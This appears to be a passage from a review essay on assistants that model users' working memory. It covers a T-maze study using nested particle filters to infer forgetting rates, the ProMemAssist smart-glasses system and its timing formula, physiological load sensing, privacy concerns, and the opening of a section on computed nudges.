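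Lingering helps because each sighting is forgotten separately. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives three chances to forget with probability 0.216. A user who looks for three steps in a row, and whose last sighting then faces those three chances, keeps at least one sighting with probability 0.37. The benefit soon levels off because earlier sightings fade while the user collects new ones, and even looking indefinitely would not raise the probability above about 0.44.

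Whether a user should go back depends on the time limit as well as on memory. Suppose a round trip from the junction to the room takes four steps, and the user has probability $r$ of still remembering the object when it returns to the junction. With a limit of $M$ steps, each trip reduces the reward by 3.6/$M$, and a user who keeps going back until it remembers will make $1/r$ trips on average. Guessing immediately reduces the expected reward by about half, so going back is better when $r$ is above roughly 7.2/$M$. If $M$ is 300, the threshold is 0.024, and users with θ at 0.6 ($r$ = 0.064) and 0.7 ($r$ = 0.027) should both go back. If $M$ is 100, the threshold is 0.072, and both should guess, as a user with no memory does. An assistant that infers users' memory from whether they go back will therefore get it wrong if it misjudges how much of a hurry they are in.

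### From one action to a forgetting rate

Suppose the assistant considers only two forgetting rates, 0.2 and 0.6, and thinks them equally likely. The user has seen the ball, has had three chances to forget it, and is now at the junction. Suppose too that users who have forgotten go back to check 90 per cent of the time, and users who remember do so 5 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) The chance of seeing the user go back is then

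$$\theta = 0.2:\quad 0.488 \times 0.9 + 0.512 \times 0.05 \approx 0.465$$

$$\theta = 0.6:\quad 0.936 \times 0.9 + 0.064 \times 0.05 \approx 0.846$$

If the user goes back, Bayes' rule gives the higher rate a probability of 0.846 / (0.846 + 0.465), or about 0.65. The same figures give the probability that the user has forgotten the ball at this moment.

| | Probability that θ is 0.6 | Probability that the user has forgotten |
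|---|---|---|
| Before the user acts | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The user goes back | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| The user goes on to an end | 0.22 | 0.21 |

A single action is much stronger evidence about the user's cognitive state than about the bound. After one recheck, the assistant is nearly certain that the user has forgotten the ball, but it still has little idea whether the user is generally forgetful or has a good memory and had an ordinary lapse. It hardly needs to know the forgetting rate θ to offer a reminder at that point. The rate matters for predicting, before the user turns back, how likely they are to have forgotten the ball.

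Evidence about the forgetting rate accumulates slowly and unevenly. Each recheck multiplies the odds in favour of a rate of 0.6 by 1.8, so the assistant would need five rechecks in a row to be 95 per cent sure. A single trip without a recheck divides the odds by about 3.5, which cancels the evidence from slightly more than two rechecks.

### Nested particle filtering

With eleven possible rates and long histories, the assistant has far more combinations to consider. It needs a joint posterior over the forgetting rate and the remembered history, because each is evidence about the other. *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models* (Crisan and Míguez, 2013) presents a method for problems like this, in which a fixed unknown quantity governs a changing hidden state. An outer filter keeps a set of candidate values for the fixed quantity.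 Each candidate has its own inner filter, which tracks the hidden state assuming that candidate is correct.

In the maze, the outer candidates are forgetting rates and the inner particles are simulated memories. After each of the user's actions, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues use does the following:

1. For every candidate rate, it updates each simulated memory with what the user has just seen and done, and applies that rate of forgetting.
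2. It computes the belief that a user with that memory would hold.
3. It looks up how probable the user's actual action would be, given that belief and the policy for that rate.
4. It raises the weight of the memories that made the action probable, and raises the weight of a candidate rate if its memories did so on average.

For candidate $\theta^i$, with memories numbered $j$, the last step is

$$w^i \leftarrow \frac{w^i \sum_j w^{(i,j)}\,\pi(a \mid \tilde b^{(i,j)};\theta^i)}{\sum_{i'} w^{i'} \sum_j w^{(i',j)}\,\pi(a \mid \tilde b^{(i',j)};\theta^{i'})}$$

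In the two-rate example, now with 1,000 simulated memories for each rate, about 512 memories under θ = 0.2 still contain the ball when the user reaches the junction, compared with about 64 under θ = 0.6. When the user turns back, each memory that contains the ball gets a weight of 0.05 and each of the others gets 0.9. The average is about 0.465 for θ = 0.2 and 0.846 for θ = 0.6, the same as before, which shifts the weights of the rates to 0.35 and 0.65. The same calculation also updates the estimate of what the user currently knows, because the inner weights have moved almost entirely to the memories without the ball.

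Zhu and colleagues estimate that exact inference takes on the order of $|S|^t\,t!$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the maze. Their filter takes on the order of $N_\theta N_{\tilde h}\,t\,|S|$, where $N_\theta$ is the number of candidate rates and $N_{\tilde h}$ the number of memories for each. With 20 states, ten steps, eleven rates and 100 memories per rate, the formulas taken at face value give 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for exact inference and 220,000 for the filter. The filter's computation still grows with $t$, because the modelled user goes back over its entire history at every step, whereas the general method of Crisan and Míguez needs a constant amount of computation per step.

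Like the wire-cutting task, the T-maze is probably simple enough for an exact calculation. If one surviving sighting is enough to identify the object, and every sighting is equally likely to fade, only the number of sightings left in memory matters. That number can be updated one step at a time, so the exact calculation needs only a few probabilities for each of the eleven rates. The particles would become useful in a task where the user remembers many different things, some of them only partly informative.

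A second simplification is the fixed list of rates. Such filters normally "jitter" their outer particles, nudging each candidate slightly so that the search can move towards better values. Crisan and Míguez warn that when the data point far from what the prior suggested, a grid chosen in advance performs poorly unless it is very large. Zhu and colleagues have a practical reason to accept a fixed grid, since every new value of θ would need a newly trained policy. Eleven values cover a single rate between 0 and 1 well enough. If the user model had a second bound with eleven values, such as a memory capacity, it would need 121 policies, and a third would raise that to 1,331.

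### How well the method recovered the rate

Zhu and colleagues simulated users at all eleven rates, with five random seeds, and let the assistant watch each for 100 steps. The assistant initially gave every rate the same probability. After 100 steps, the mean of the posterior differed from the true rate by 0.0087 on average, with a standard error of 0.0035. The error was 90 per cent lower at step 45 than after the first step, and 95 per cent lower at step 78. Most of the improvement came within 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze.

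The average error of 0.0087 is less impressive than it looks, because the true rate was always one of the eleven values on the assistant's list. Those values were 0.1 apart, so the average is what you would get if the assistant chose a neighbouring value in about one run in eleven and the exact value in the rest. That is still a good result, but it measures how well the method picks from a list that contains the true rate. A person's rate could be 0.25, which is not on the list.

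Some rates also took time to tell apart. In a run where the true rate was 0.4, the posterior first concentrated on 0.4 and 0.6 before gradually settling on 0.4. Zhu and colleagues present this as a problem of identifiability, since different bounds can lead to similar actions. But if behaviour changed smoothly with θ, the nearest rates should have been the hardest to distinguish, so it is odd that the posterior concentrated on 0.6 rather than 0.5. One possible explanation is that each policy was trained separately, and the policy for 0.5 happened to behave differently from the other two.

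If so, some of the method's success may come from recognising those habits. The assistant interpreted the simulated users with the same policies that drove them, so it could identify a user's forgetting rate from a quirk of training as reliably as from a real effect of forgetting. A person who forgets at a rate of 0.5 would not have that quirk. A simple check would be to train a second set of eleven policies from different starting points, use them to drive the users, and have the assistant interpret the users' behaviour with the first set.

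The test of sensitivity to noise has a more basic problem. The softmax formula in the paper by Zhu and colleagues multiplies each action's value by τ, which the text calls an inverse temperature, so a higher τ should make the user more consistent. But in the appendix, a high τ is described as making actions more random, and this is given as the reason the estimate converged more slowly and ended up less accurate at τ = 10 than at 1, 3 or 5. These descriptions can't both be right, so either the experiments divided by τ, or noise doesn't explain the poor result at τ = 10.

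The main results use τ = 3, so the difference matters for them as well. Suppose a user who remembers the ball is choosing between an end worth 0.8 and an end worth nothing. The user picks correctly 92 per cent of the time if τ multiplies the values, but only 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, if τ divides them. The real percentages may differ from both, because the training algorithm learns action probabilities directly and its internal scores need not be in units of reward. The filter also takes τ as given and estimates only θ and the memory, so the experiments don't test whether an assistant could estimate a user's forgetting and randomness at the same time.

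### Silence, a reminder or an instruction

Zhu and colleagues then trained the assistant to use its estimate to decide when to help. At each step it can stay silent, give a memory hint that restores an earlier observation ("you saw a ball"), or give an action hint that recommends the next move ("turn right"). The assistant's reward is the user's reward minus a penalty for each hint, which is small for memory hints and larger for action hints. It learned when to use each option by reinforcement learning, with the filter's estimates as input. A fixed rule chooses the content of the hints, either supplying the best move or picking an observation from a list of important ones.

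The assistant's choice also depends on how the user will react, which the model determines by two assumed rules. The user always believes a memory hint, which overwrites the faded entry in its history. It follows an action hint only when it is unsure what to do, meaning that the entropy of its policy is above a threshold. Entropy is higher when the probabilities of the possible actions are more evenly spread. At the junction, a user who has forgotten is split evenly between the two ends and has an entropy of 0.69, while a user who remembers, and would choose correctly 92 per cent of the time, has an entropy of 0.29. With any threshold between these values, only the user who has forgotten would follow the action hint.

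Suppose that, in a single decision, reaching the correct end earns a reward of 0.8 and giving a memory hint carries a penalty of 0.2. A user who has forgotten will guess, so the hint raises the expected reward by 0.4 before the penalty. It adds nothing for a user who remembers. The assistant should therefore give the hint when the probability that the user has forgotten is above one half. After three chances to forget, that probability is 0.488 at θ = 0.2, so the assistant should stay silent, and 0.936 at θ = 0.6, so it should give the hint. If the penalty were 0.1, the assistant should remind both users.

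The assistant's learned policy follows this pattern. It rarely intervened for users with θ at 0.3 or below, gave noticeably more hints of both kinds between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on action hints from 0.9 upwards. In one representative run, the reminders for moderately forgetful users came near the end of each trip, just before the turn. Zhu and colleagues don't give numerical costs for the hints, and the example above suggests that different costs would move these boundaries. The change above 0.3 is therefore specific to this simulation and doesn't show how forgetful people must be before they need help.

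Zhu and colleagues suggest that the most forgetful users get action hints because they would lose a reminder immediately. But in the published order of events, forgetting happens before the hint, so even a user with no memory would keep the reminded fact for one decision, which is enough at the final turn. The details of the model point to a different explanation, at least for this user. A memory hint can only restore something the user has already seen, and a user with no memory has learned to skip the room. The assistant usually has nothing to remind it of, so it can only help with an action hint.

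The assistant also knows where the goal is, which few real assistants would. Its instructions are always correct, and only the penalty for giving them stops it from giving one at every junction. An assistant that knew where a lost phone was could just tell the user, and would have little use for a model of forgetting. Reminders are a more realistic form of help because they require only a record of what the user saw. Even reminders would be difficult outside a maze, where the assistant would have to know what the person looked at and decide which of the day's many observations to mention.

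The published results describe which hints the assistant gave and when. They don't include users' scores with and without the assistant, or a comparison with a simple rule such as giving a reminder before every turn. So although the assistant clearly adapts to θ, we don't know how much the adaptation helps.

### What real people do when they recheck

The inference relies heavily on the assumption that people look back because they have forgotten. In *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024), people kept looking back even when they had good reason to stop. Fifteen participants searched a display for any of one, two or four coloured shapes. These target shapes stayed available at the side of the screen, and each set stayed the same for 25 searches in a row. By the last search, people looking for four shapes still checked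 them 1.79 times on average, and people looking for two checked about once every two searches. Only people looking for one shape had almost stopped checking.

In a second experiment, 14 people lost access to the shapes after 15 searches. Their speed and accuracy did not change significantly, although the samples were small and Hoogerbrugge and colleagues don't regard the evidence as conclusive. Many of the earlier checks therefore seem to have been unnecessary. People also checked more when the display contained no target and after they had made a mistake, which suggests that they were partly seeking reassurance. Checking was still related to memory, since in a later test people were worst at recognising the sets they had checked most often.

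Glancing to the side takes much less effort than walking back down a hallway, so people in a real maze would presumably recheck less. But most assistants will be watching easy checks, such as a glance at a recipe or a second look at a message. In *The rise and fall of memories*, Sahakian, Gayet and colleagues (2025) had 46 students copy arrangements of eight items at their own pace. The students went back to look at the example an average of 6.3 times per arrangement. That is little more than one item per visit, so they seem to have been choosing to memorise very little at a time. An assistant that took every visit as a sign of forgetting would greatly underestimate their memory.

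More data wouldn't correct that kind of mistake. In the two-rate example, a user with θ at 0.2 might like to be sure and recheck 60 per cent of the time even when they remember. Including the times when they have forgotten, they would go back on about three trips in four. The assistant still assumes that people who remember go back only 5 per cent of the time, so after 20 trips with 15 rechecks it would assign a 94 per cent probability to θ being 0.6. The assistant can't detect this misspecification from its own confidence, which grows as the evidence comes in.

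### Do people know how forgetful they are?

Each simulated user's policy in the maze is perfectly suited to its forgetting rate. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, measured how closely real people come to this. Their 600 participants did a demanding short-term memory task, remembering 59 per cent of the targets unaided and 96 per cent with reminders. On each trial they could earn ten points per target from memory, or between two and nine with reminders. Someone who gets 60 per cent right from memory and everything right with reminders should be indifferent between the two when each target is worth six points with reminders. Boldt and colleagues compared each person's ideal switching point with the one they actually used.

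On average, people predicted scores only 3.6 percentage points lower than they achieved, and favoured reminders by only about half a point more than they should have. But individuals differed widely. The ideal and actual switching points had a correlation of only 0.36, so the ideal accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the actual ones. People with more symptoms of compulsivity tended to be overconfident and to use fewer reminders, while those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression tended to be underconfident.

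*Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (2019) also found that people set more reminders when they felt less confident, regardless of how well they actually remembered. Rechecking and setting reminders are therefore evidence of how good people think their memory is, and only indirect evidence of how good it is. The worst case for the maze assistant is someone who forgets quickly but is overconfident. They go straight on without checking, which looks like good memory, so the assistant stays silent. It would eventually correct its estimate after seeing wrong turns, but those are the errors it is supposed to prevent.

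The model could be extended to allow for this by having the assistant estimate two rates for each user, the real one and the one the user believes. The real rate would govern how the simulated memories fade, and the believed rate would determine which policy the user follows. The eleven existing policies cover every believed rate, so this version would need no new training, only an outer filter with 121 combinations of the two rates. It would be hard to use behaviour to tell the two rates apart, and especially hard to distinguish users who are both forgetful and anxious about it from users who are merely anxious.

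The acceptance rule for action hints has the same weakness. In the maze, forgetting always leaves the user uncertain, because a forgotten sighting is replaced by a default value and never by a memory of the wrong object. The users who need an instruction are therefore the ones who will accept it. Zhu and colleagues mention "missing or fake memories" as causes of irrational behaviour, but they simulate only missing ones. Under this rule, a person who clearly but wrongly remembers leaving the phone in the bedroom would be confident and ignore the instruction. A memory hint would work on that person only because users in the model always believe memory hints.

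### A constant rate of forgetting

The maze model also assumes that θ stays the same from one trip to the next. This assumption has some support. *Are stronger memories forgotten more slowly?* cites earlier findings that people lose visual information at different rates over a few seconds, and that each person's rate is stable across testing sessions. The paper itself found no evidence that stronger memories fade more slowly.

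It is less clear whether looking for longer protects a memory. In the copying task of Sahakian and colleagues, the odds that someone would place an item correctly were multiplied by about 0.71 with each second of delay. With an extra second of looking, the odds fell more slowly, by a multiple of about 0.76 per second. The maze model would predict a similar effect, because a user who looks for longer collects more sightings, and it takes longer for all of them to disappear. But in two experiments with set viewing times and delays, in which people had to answer, longer viewing made their reports more precise without slowing the decline.

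Sahakian and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people in the copying task were free to hold back. When they felt unsure about an item, they could leave it unplaced and look again, so the measured decline combines what they remembered with how willing they were to act on it. An assistant sees only this kind of free behaviour. If it fits a forgetting rate to that behaviour, the estimate will include the person's caution and may be wrong when the person has to act without another look.

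The copying task would also be a good way to test the method on people. Like the maze, it is self-paced and makes looking optional, and it records what each person saw, for how long, and what they did next. The same participants could take a fixed memory test on another day to check whether the forgetting rate inferred from their copying predicted their score. The obvious baseline would be an assistant that only counted how often each person looked back.

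## Timing help by a guess at working memory: smart glasses

The assistant in the maze received a complete record of what the user had seen. Smart glasses come closer than most devices to providing such a record in daily life, because their camera and microphone pick up much of what the wearer sees and hears. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant, built on a prototype pair, that guesses what is in the wearer's working memory and uses the guess to decide when to speak. Twelve people tried it during tasks such as laying a table and packing a bag.

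The assistants in the wire-cutting task and the maze each started with a range of possible capacities or forgetting rates and narrowed it down by watching the person. ProMemAssist uses the same capacity and forgetting rate for everyone. It keeps a single list of what the wearer is assumed to have in mind, without probabilities. The wearer's actions change the list only by bringing new things into view or earshot, so the system can't detect errors in the list.

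### From a camera frame to a memory slot

Once a second, the glasses send images and sound to a laptop, where one program identifies objects and another transcribes speech. A model called CLIP then turns each object or phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for pictures and words that have related meanings. Almost every later step depends on how similar two of these vectors are.

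The system keeps a "perception memory" with seven slots, shared by objects and speech. When an object such as a banana comes into view, the system compares it with the items already stored. If its similarity to one of them is above 0.95, the system treats the banana as remembered and restarts that item's clock. Otherwise it adds the banana as a new item. Each item has three scores. Recency is $1 - t/30$, where $t$ is the number of seconds since the glasses last detected the item. Relevance is the item's average similarity to short descriptions of what the wearer is doing. A language model scores importance, and its instructions suggest 0.9 for a hot cup of coffee near a child and 0.1 for a phone notification during work.

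When all seven slots are full, the new item replaces the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{score} = 0.3 \times \text{recency} + 0.4 \times \text{relevance} + 0.3 \times \text{importance}$$

In an illustration by Pu and colleagues, the banana displaces an item with a recency of 0.3, a relevance of 0.4 and an importance of 0.2. That item's score is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.31. Its recency of 0.3 means the glasses last detected it 21 seconds earlier.

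The system then tries to add the banana to a chunk, a group of related items with a one-sentence summary such as "The user is setting up a dinner table with guests." These summaries are also the descriptions the system uses to judge relevance. The banana's score for a chunk is 0.6 times its similarity to the summary plus 0.4 times its average similarity to the chunk's items. With invented similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.52, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the banana joins the dinner chunk. If the score had been below the threshold, the banana would have started a new chunk. The system holds up to four chunks, and a fifth replaces the one whose items have the lowest average score.

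Pu and colleagues use Miller's seven slots and Cowan's four chunks as the sizes of two stores, but the numbers are rival estimates of one limit. ProMemAssist also departs from Baddeley and Hitch's model, in which images and speech have separate stores. It holds both in shared slots, so the sight of a vase can push out something a guest has just said. Each new detection of an object restarts its clock, so a bottle counts as fresh in memory for as long as it stays in the camera's view, even if the wearer stopped noticing it minutes ago.

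### When to speak

After each update, a language model may propose a spoken message. ProMemAssist evaluates the message as if it were a new item about to enter the wearer's memory:

$$\text{utility} = (0.6\,I + 0.4\,R) - (C_D + C_I)$$

$I$ and $R$ are the importance and relevance of the message. $C_D$ is the cost of displacement, which is the score of the item that the message would push out. $C_I$ is the cost of interference, which is the average dissimilarity (one minus the similarity) between the message and the speech already in memory. The comparison is with speech because the message is spoken and competes with other speech. If the utility is above 0.75, the system speaks at once. If it is between 0 and 0.75, the system holds the message and recalculates the utility at later updates. If it is zero or less, the system discards the message.

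One of the paper's example messages is "You might need more utensils for all guests." Suppose it has an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, and would displace the item that scored 0.31. (Every figure here except the 0.31 is invented.) Memory holds three spoken remarks, about setting out plates, two guests coming and tomorrow's weather. If their similarities to the message are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the interference cost is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.43. The value of the message is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86, and its utility is 0.86 − 0.31 − 0.43 = 0.12. With these figures the system holds the message back, although in the paper's walkthrough it delivers it immediately.

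The mismatch probably comes from the weights. Pu and colleagues say a message's value ranges from 0 to 2, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it can't exceed 1. A perfect message that caused no interference would score only 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, so the system would hold it for at least six seconds, until the item it would displace had faded enough. The range of 0 to 2 would be right if the system added importance and relevance without weighting them. The table compares the two versions, with a fire warning as a third message. The warning has an importance of 0.9 but little to do with dinner, so its relevance is 0.2 and its interference cost is 0.8.

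| Message | Utility with the weights | Utility without them |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, no interference | 0.69 (hold) | 1.69 (speak) |
| More utensils | 0.12 (hold) | 0.96 (speak) |
| Fire warning | −0.49 (discard) | −0.01 (discard) |

In the study, ProMemAssist delivered 130 of its 218 candidate messages immediately, which is hard to reconcile with the printed weights. Some messages could have passed early in a task, if an empty slot means no displacement penalty and nobody has spoken recently. But most of the 130 probably passed because the running system did not use the weights as printed. Anyone who rebuilds ProMemAssist from the paper will have to choose between a system that rarely delivers messages and one that delivers them fairly often.

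The fire warning fails in both versions because being off topic counts against it twice, by lowering its relevance and raising its interference. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that urgent messages may have to override the formula. Ordinary messages face the same double penalty, so much of the apparent sensitivity to the wearer's memory may be a preference for messages that match the current conversation.

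### Fewer messages, about as many welcome ones

Pu and colleagues built a baseline in which a language model received the same kind of observations and decided for itself whether to speak. They instructed it to stay silent if a message would be repetitive or would interrupt more than it helped. The 12 participants were research engineers and scientists from an internal pool. Each did four tabletop tasks (setting a dining table, organising a desk, packing for a work trip and arranging a living room), two with each system. Meanwhile, the experimenter made scripted remarks, some useful (the conference is formal, so pack the tie) and some irrelevant.

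| | ProMemAssist | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Times the system took in new information | 395 | 534 |
| Candidate messages | 218 | 332 |
| Messages delivered at once | 130 | 332 |
| Positive responses | 32 (24.6%) | 31 (9.3%) |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 2.32 | 3.14 |
| Perceived interruption, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 5.18 |

Each task took about three minutes, so the baseline gave a message roughly every 13 seconds and ProMemAssist every 32. A response counted as positive if the participant visibly or verbally welcomed a message, or acted on it. ProMemAssist got about as many positive responses as the baseline with 61 per cent fewer messages. Dropping the same share of baseline messages at random would have left about 12 welcome ones. Either ProMemAssist kept the better messages, or people paid more attention to each message because there were fewer of them. A baseline limited to one message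 every 30 seconds would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The timing rule accounts for less than half of the reduction. ProMemAssist immediately delivered 202 fewer messages than the baseline, but it also proposed 114 fewer. The prompt for its message writer included a summary of the wearer's recent context and a history of earlier messages, while the published prompt for the baseline's messages contains only the latest information. The baseline may have repeated messages because it had no record of what it had already sent. An assistant can keep that record without modelling the wearer's memory.

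The rule stopped the other 88 messages, but it discarded 57 of them and deferred only 31. Pu and colleagues don't report how many of the 31 the wearer eventually heard. Since only deferral changes when a message arrives, the study mostly tests choosing what to say and gives little evidence about choosing when to say it. A filter that used the importance score alone might have done as well. Pu and colleagues leave separate tests of the formula's parts to future work.

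Participants' ratings are weaker evidence than the message counts. Frustration was the only one of ten ratings that differed significantly (p = 0.043), and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result 40 per cent of the time even if the systems were equally good. Participants did not rate ProMemAssist significantly better on timing, the study's main question, or on interruption (p = 0.158). With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In the interviews, some participants described one. "It felt like it waited until I was done," said one participant, who had not been told how either system worked. Others cared more about what the assistant said, and five felt they had little control over it because they couldn't give it feedback.

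### Whether the list matched anyone's memory

ProMemAssist could have produced all of these results even if its list bore no relation to what the wearers had in mind. Pu and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and did not check it against anyone's memory, although doing so would be simple. An experimenter could stop a task at a random moment, cover the table, and ask the participant what was on it and what anyone had just said. The experimenter could then compare the answers with the seven items on the model's list, and with a plain list of the last seven things the glasses had picked up. If the plain list matched just as well, the relevance and importance scores would add nothing to the model of memory.

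The list would probably contain things the wearer never noticed, because a camera records what is in front of a person, not what they attend to. In the study, the system sometimes stored information prompted by the experimenter's actions instead of the wearer's. Eye tracking would help with this. Pu and colleagues cite Project Aria for their prototype, and *GazeMind* (2026), which estimates cognitive load from eye movements, gives the Aria glasses as an example of a device with built-in eye tracking. But a person who looks at something may still not remember it, as with the people who kept rechecking the same shapes for 25 searches.

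*What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* treats capacity as something that differs between people. An assistant that assumes everyone has seven slots will therefore interrupt people with smaller capacities too readily, and they are the people least able to cope with interruptions. Suppose the seven items score 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.31, and the wearer can hold only the top four. A message would then push out the item scoring 0.60 instead of the one scoring 0.31. With importance and relevance added, the utility of the message about utensils would fall from 0.96 to 0.67, and the system should hold it back. A short memory test when the wearer first puts on the glasses could supply a better starting figure.

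The 30-second clock is also the same for everyone, whatever they are doing. In *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (Norris, Hall and colleagues, 2018), people memorised a list, then named colours for 12 seconds before recalling it. They forgot much more when they had to name a colour every 500 milliseconds than every 750. They also forgot more at the slower pace when they did a Stroop task, in which the colours conflict with the words. ProMemAssist would assign an item from 12 seconds ago a recency of 0.6 in all three cases, regardless of the pace or type of task.

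### Do similar messages interfere less?

The interference cost is based on the assumption that a message does less harm when it resembles what the wearer is holding in mind, because the wearer can combine the two. *Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory* supports this by describing how people can use the relationship between "piano, guitar, flute" to keep the list in mind. A remark about utensils fits with one about plates in much the same way.

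A rival theory predicts the opposite. *Retrieval and Encoding Interference* summarises Oberauer and Kliegl's account, in which memory stores each item as a set of features and two items that share a feature compete for it. The item that loses the feature becomes harder to tell apart from others and so harder to retrieve. *Phonological similarity in the serial recall task hinders item recall* (Roodenrys, Guitard and colleagues, 2022) reports an effect of this kind in two experiments, with 60 and 57 people, who recalled fewer words from lists of similar-sounding words. *The Item versus the Object in Memory* notes that some studies find more interference from related material and others find less.

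Part of the conflict may come from different kinds of similarity, since CLIP mainly captures meaning, while Roodenrys and colleagues varied sound. A message on the same topic as what the wearer is remembering can also be easy to confuse with it. Someone remembering that four guests are coming may forget the number on hearing that there are six forks in the drawer. ProMemAssist would give that message a low interference cost because both are about dinner.

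Pu and colleagues reply that the rival theories concern tasks in which people memorise things and recall them later, whereas their participants were receiving advice about what they were doing. That is a fair reason not to apply the laboratory results directly. But if the wearers are not holding anything in memory for later, a message that displaces an item does no harm, and the formula should not penalise displacement. The wearers in the paper's examples also have things to remember. One has to count the eggs in the fridge and report back, and another hears that a potted plant needs more sun before deciding where to put it.

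When interference happens could matter as much as its direction. *Mixing and mingling in visual working memory* reports that while people are taking items in, items of the same type interfere with one another more than items of different types. While people are holding the items in mind, the items still interfere, but sharing a type no longer makes the interference worse. If speech works the same way, a similar message does extra harm only while someone else is still talking. ProMemAssist can't make that distinction, because its interference cost gives a remark from 20 seconds ago the same weight as one in progress.

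### Reading load from the body

Other researchers have tried to measure the wearer's cognitive load from the body instead of inferring what the wearer remembers from the surroundings. Chan, Zhang and Nanayakkara (2019) built Prospero, a wearable memory coach that starts a practice session when physiological signals suggest that the wearer has attention to spare. Its successor, Prompto, uses skin conductance and heart rate variability. In a study with 21 older adults, participants were more receptive to Prompto's prompts when their cognitive load was low. However, skin conductance rises with effort, arousal and attention, so an exciting conversation can look like a hard task. These signals also can't show what the wearer is keeping in mind. A memory coach can find a quiet moment for practice without this information, but an assistant needs it to tell whether the wearer has forgotten the napkins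 and should be reminded.

*Memento* (Ghosh, Jayarajah and colleagues, 2025) used body signals to decide what to remind people of. Participants explored virtual streets and buildings on a screen while wearing sensors for brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. The system treated sudden changes in these signals as signs of high attention. Among 15 people, 49.8 per cent of the changes in the raw brain signal coincided with attention to an object, as measured by eye tracking. Cleaning the brain signal and adding the other two sensors raised this to 72.6 per cent.

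In a second study, 25 people explored for five minutes, waited for five more, reviewed selected images and then tried to retrace their route. By the researchers' measure of visual similarity, those who saw the moments picked by all three sensors did about 20 to 23 per cent better than those who saw no images. Images picked by brain signals alone helped about as much as those picked by a computer-vision program that looks for memorable images without any information about the viewer. With 75 trials split among eight conditions, each had about nine, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also tested each person's memory for sequences of locations, but they used the results to account for differences in capacity, not to adapt the help.

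*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested timing more directly. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while a system, calibrated to each person's own ratings, estimated their load from skin conductance and mouse movements. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system offered an explanation. In one condition the threshold adapted to the person. For example, it fell sharply after a wrong answer without help, and rose sharply when someone refused help and answered correctly. People answered 62 per cent of questions correctly with this adaptive threshold, compared with 51 per cent when the threshold moved in the opposite direction and 55 per cent when it moved at random.

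This is better evidence for feedback than for body signals, because all three conditions used the same sensors and differed only in how the threshold moved. People accepted nearly ten explanations per block of 20 questions with the adaptive threshold, and between six and seven in the other conditions, so they may have scored higher because they received more help rather than because it was better timed. Even with the adaptive threshold, the system's estimate of whether someone needed help agreed with the person's own answer only 61 per cent of the time.

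ProMemAssist could use the adaptive threshold without new sensors. Its cut-off of 0.75 could rise when the wearer ignores a message and fall when the wearer acts on one, which would provide some of the feedback that participants asked for. Missed opportunities would be hard to detect. Liu and colleagues could count every wrong answer as one, but there are many acceptable ways to set a table, so Pu and colleagues could not systematically track when ProMemAssist should have spoken and didn't.

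### The privacy cost of continuous recording

To guess what is in the wearer's memory, ProMemAssist has to watch and listen all the time, so it also records the people around them. When a friend asks how many eggs are left, the system transcribes the question, has a language model score its importance, and may use it in a prompt for the next message. The friend has not agreed to this and may not know it is happening. Pu and colleagues note that such recording raises concerns even when the data stay on a local device, and they want wearers to have a say in when and how the system models their memory, but that would not protect the friend. The problem is growing quickly. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, cite an estimate that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210 per cent from 2023 to 2024.

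A model of working memory has the advantage here of needing very little history. With only seven items and a 30-second clock to track, a designer could delete each image within seconds of processing it. Personalisation needs a longer history. One participant wanted the assistant to learn that "I always forget my keys", which it could do only by keeping records for weeks. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) proposes using long-term information about wearers to predict what they need before they ask, which would require similar records. It also proposes letting wearers adjust or reject this unprompted help, but rejecting the help would not delete the records.

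Body sensors avoid only some of these problems. Ghosh and colleagues chose them partly because of the privacy concerns about wearable cameras. But their system helps people by replaying images of where they have been. In the experiments, those images came from a screen recording, but on a real street they would have to come from a camera that was already running at the important moment. The body signals are also revealing, and *The CHI26 Workshop on the Future of Cognitive Personal Informatics* (2026) notes that headphones and headbands with brain sensors are already on sale. With either kind of sensor, a long record of what someone needed reminding of could show that their memory was failing before they or their family noticed.

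## Attention as a cost: making useful facts cheaper to look up

An assistant can also help without keeping a record of what someone has seen. If a user is comparing phone contracts, for example, the assistant can move the cancellation fee from page six of the terms to beside the monthly price. This is a nudge. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), following a 2008 book by Thaler and Sunstein, defines a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. The best-known nudges are defaults, such as automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49 to 86 per cent.

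Designers usually find nudges by intuition and trial and error. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) proposed computing them instead. They assume that attention takes effort, so people look at a fact only if they expect it to be worth that effort. A designer can therefore steer attention by changing how much effort each fact takes to look up.

### When to stop looking

The calculation needs a model of how people decide what to look at and when to stop. Callaway and colleagues use a metalevel Markov decision process, which has four parts, $(B, C, T, r)$. The states in $B$ are the person's possible beliefs. The actions in $C$ are acts of looking or thinking, plus one special action, ⊥, which ends deliberation. $T$ describes how each look changes the belief, and $r$ gives the rewards:

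$$r(b, c) = -\text{cost}(c) \qquad\qquad r(b, \bot) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid b)\, U(a)$$

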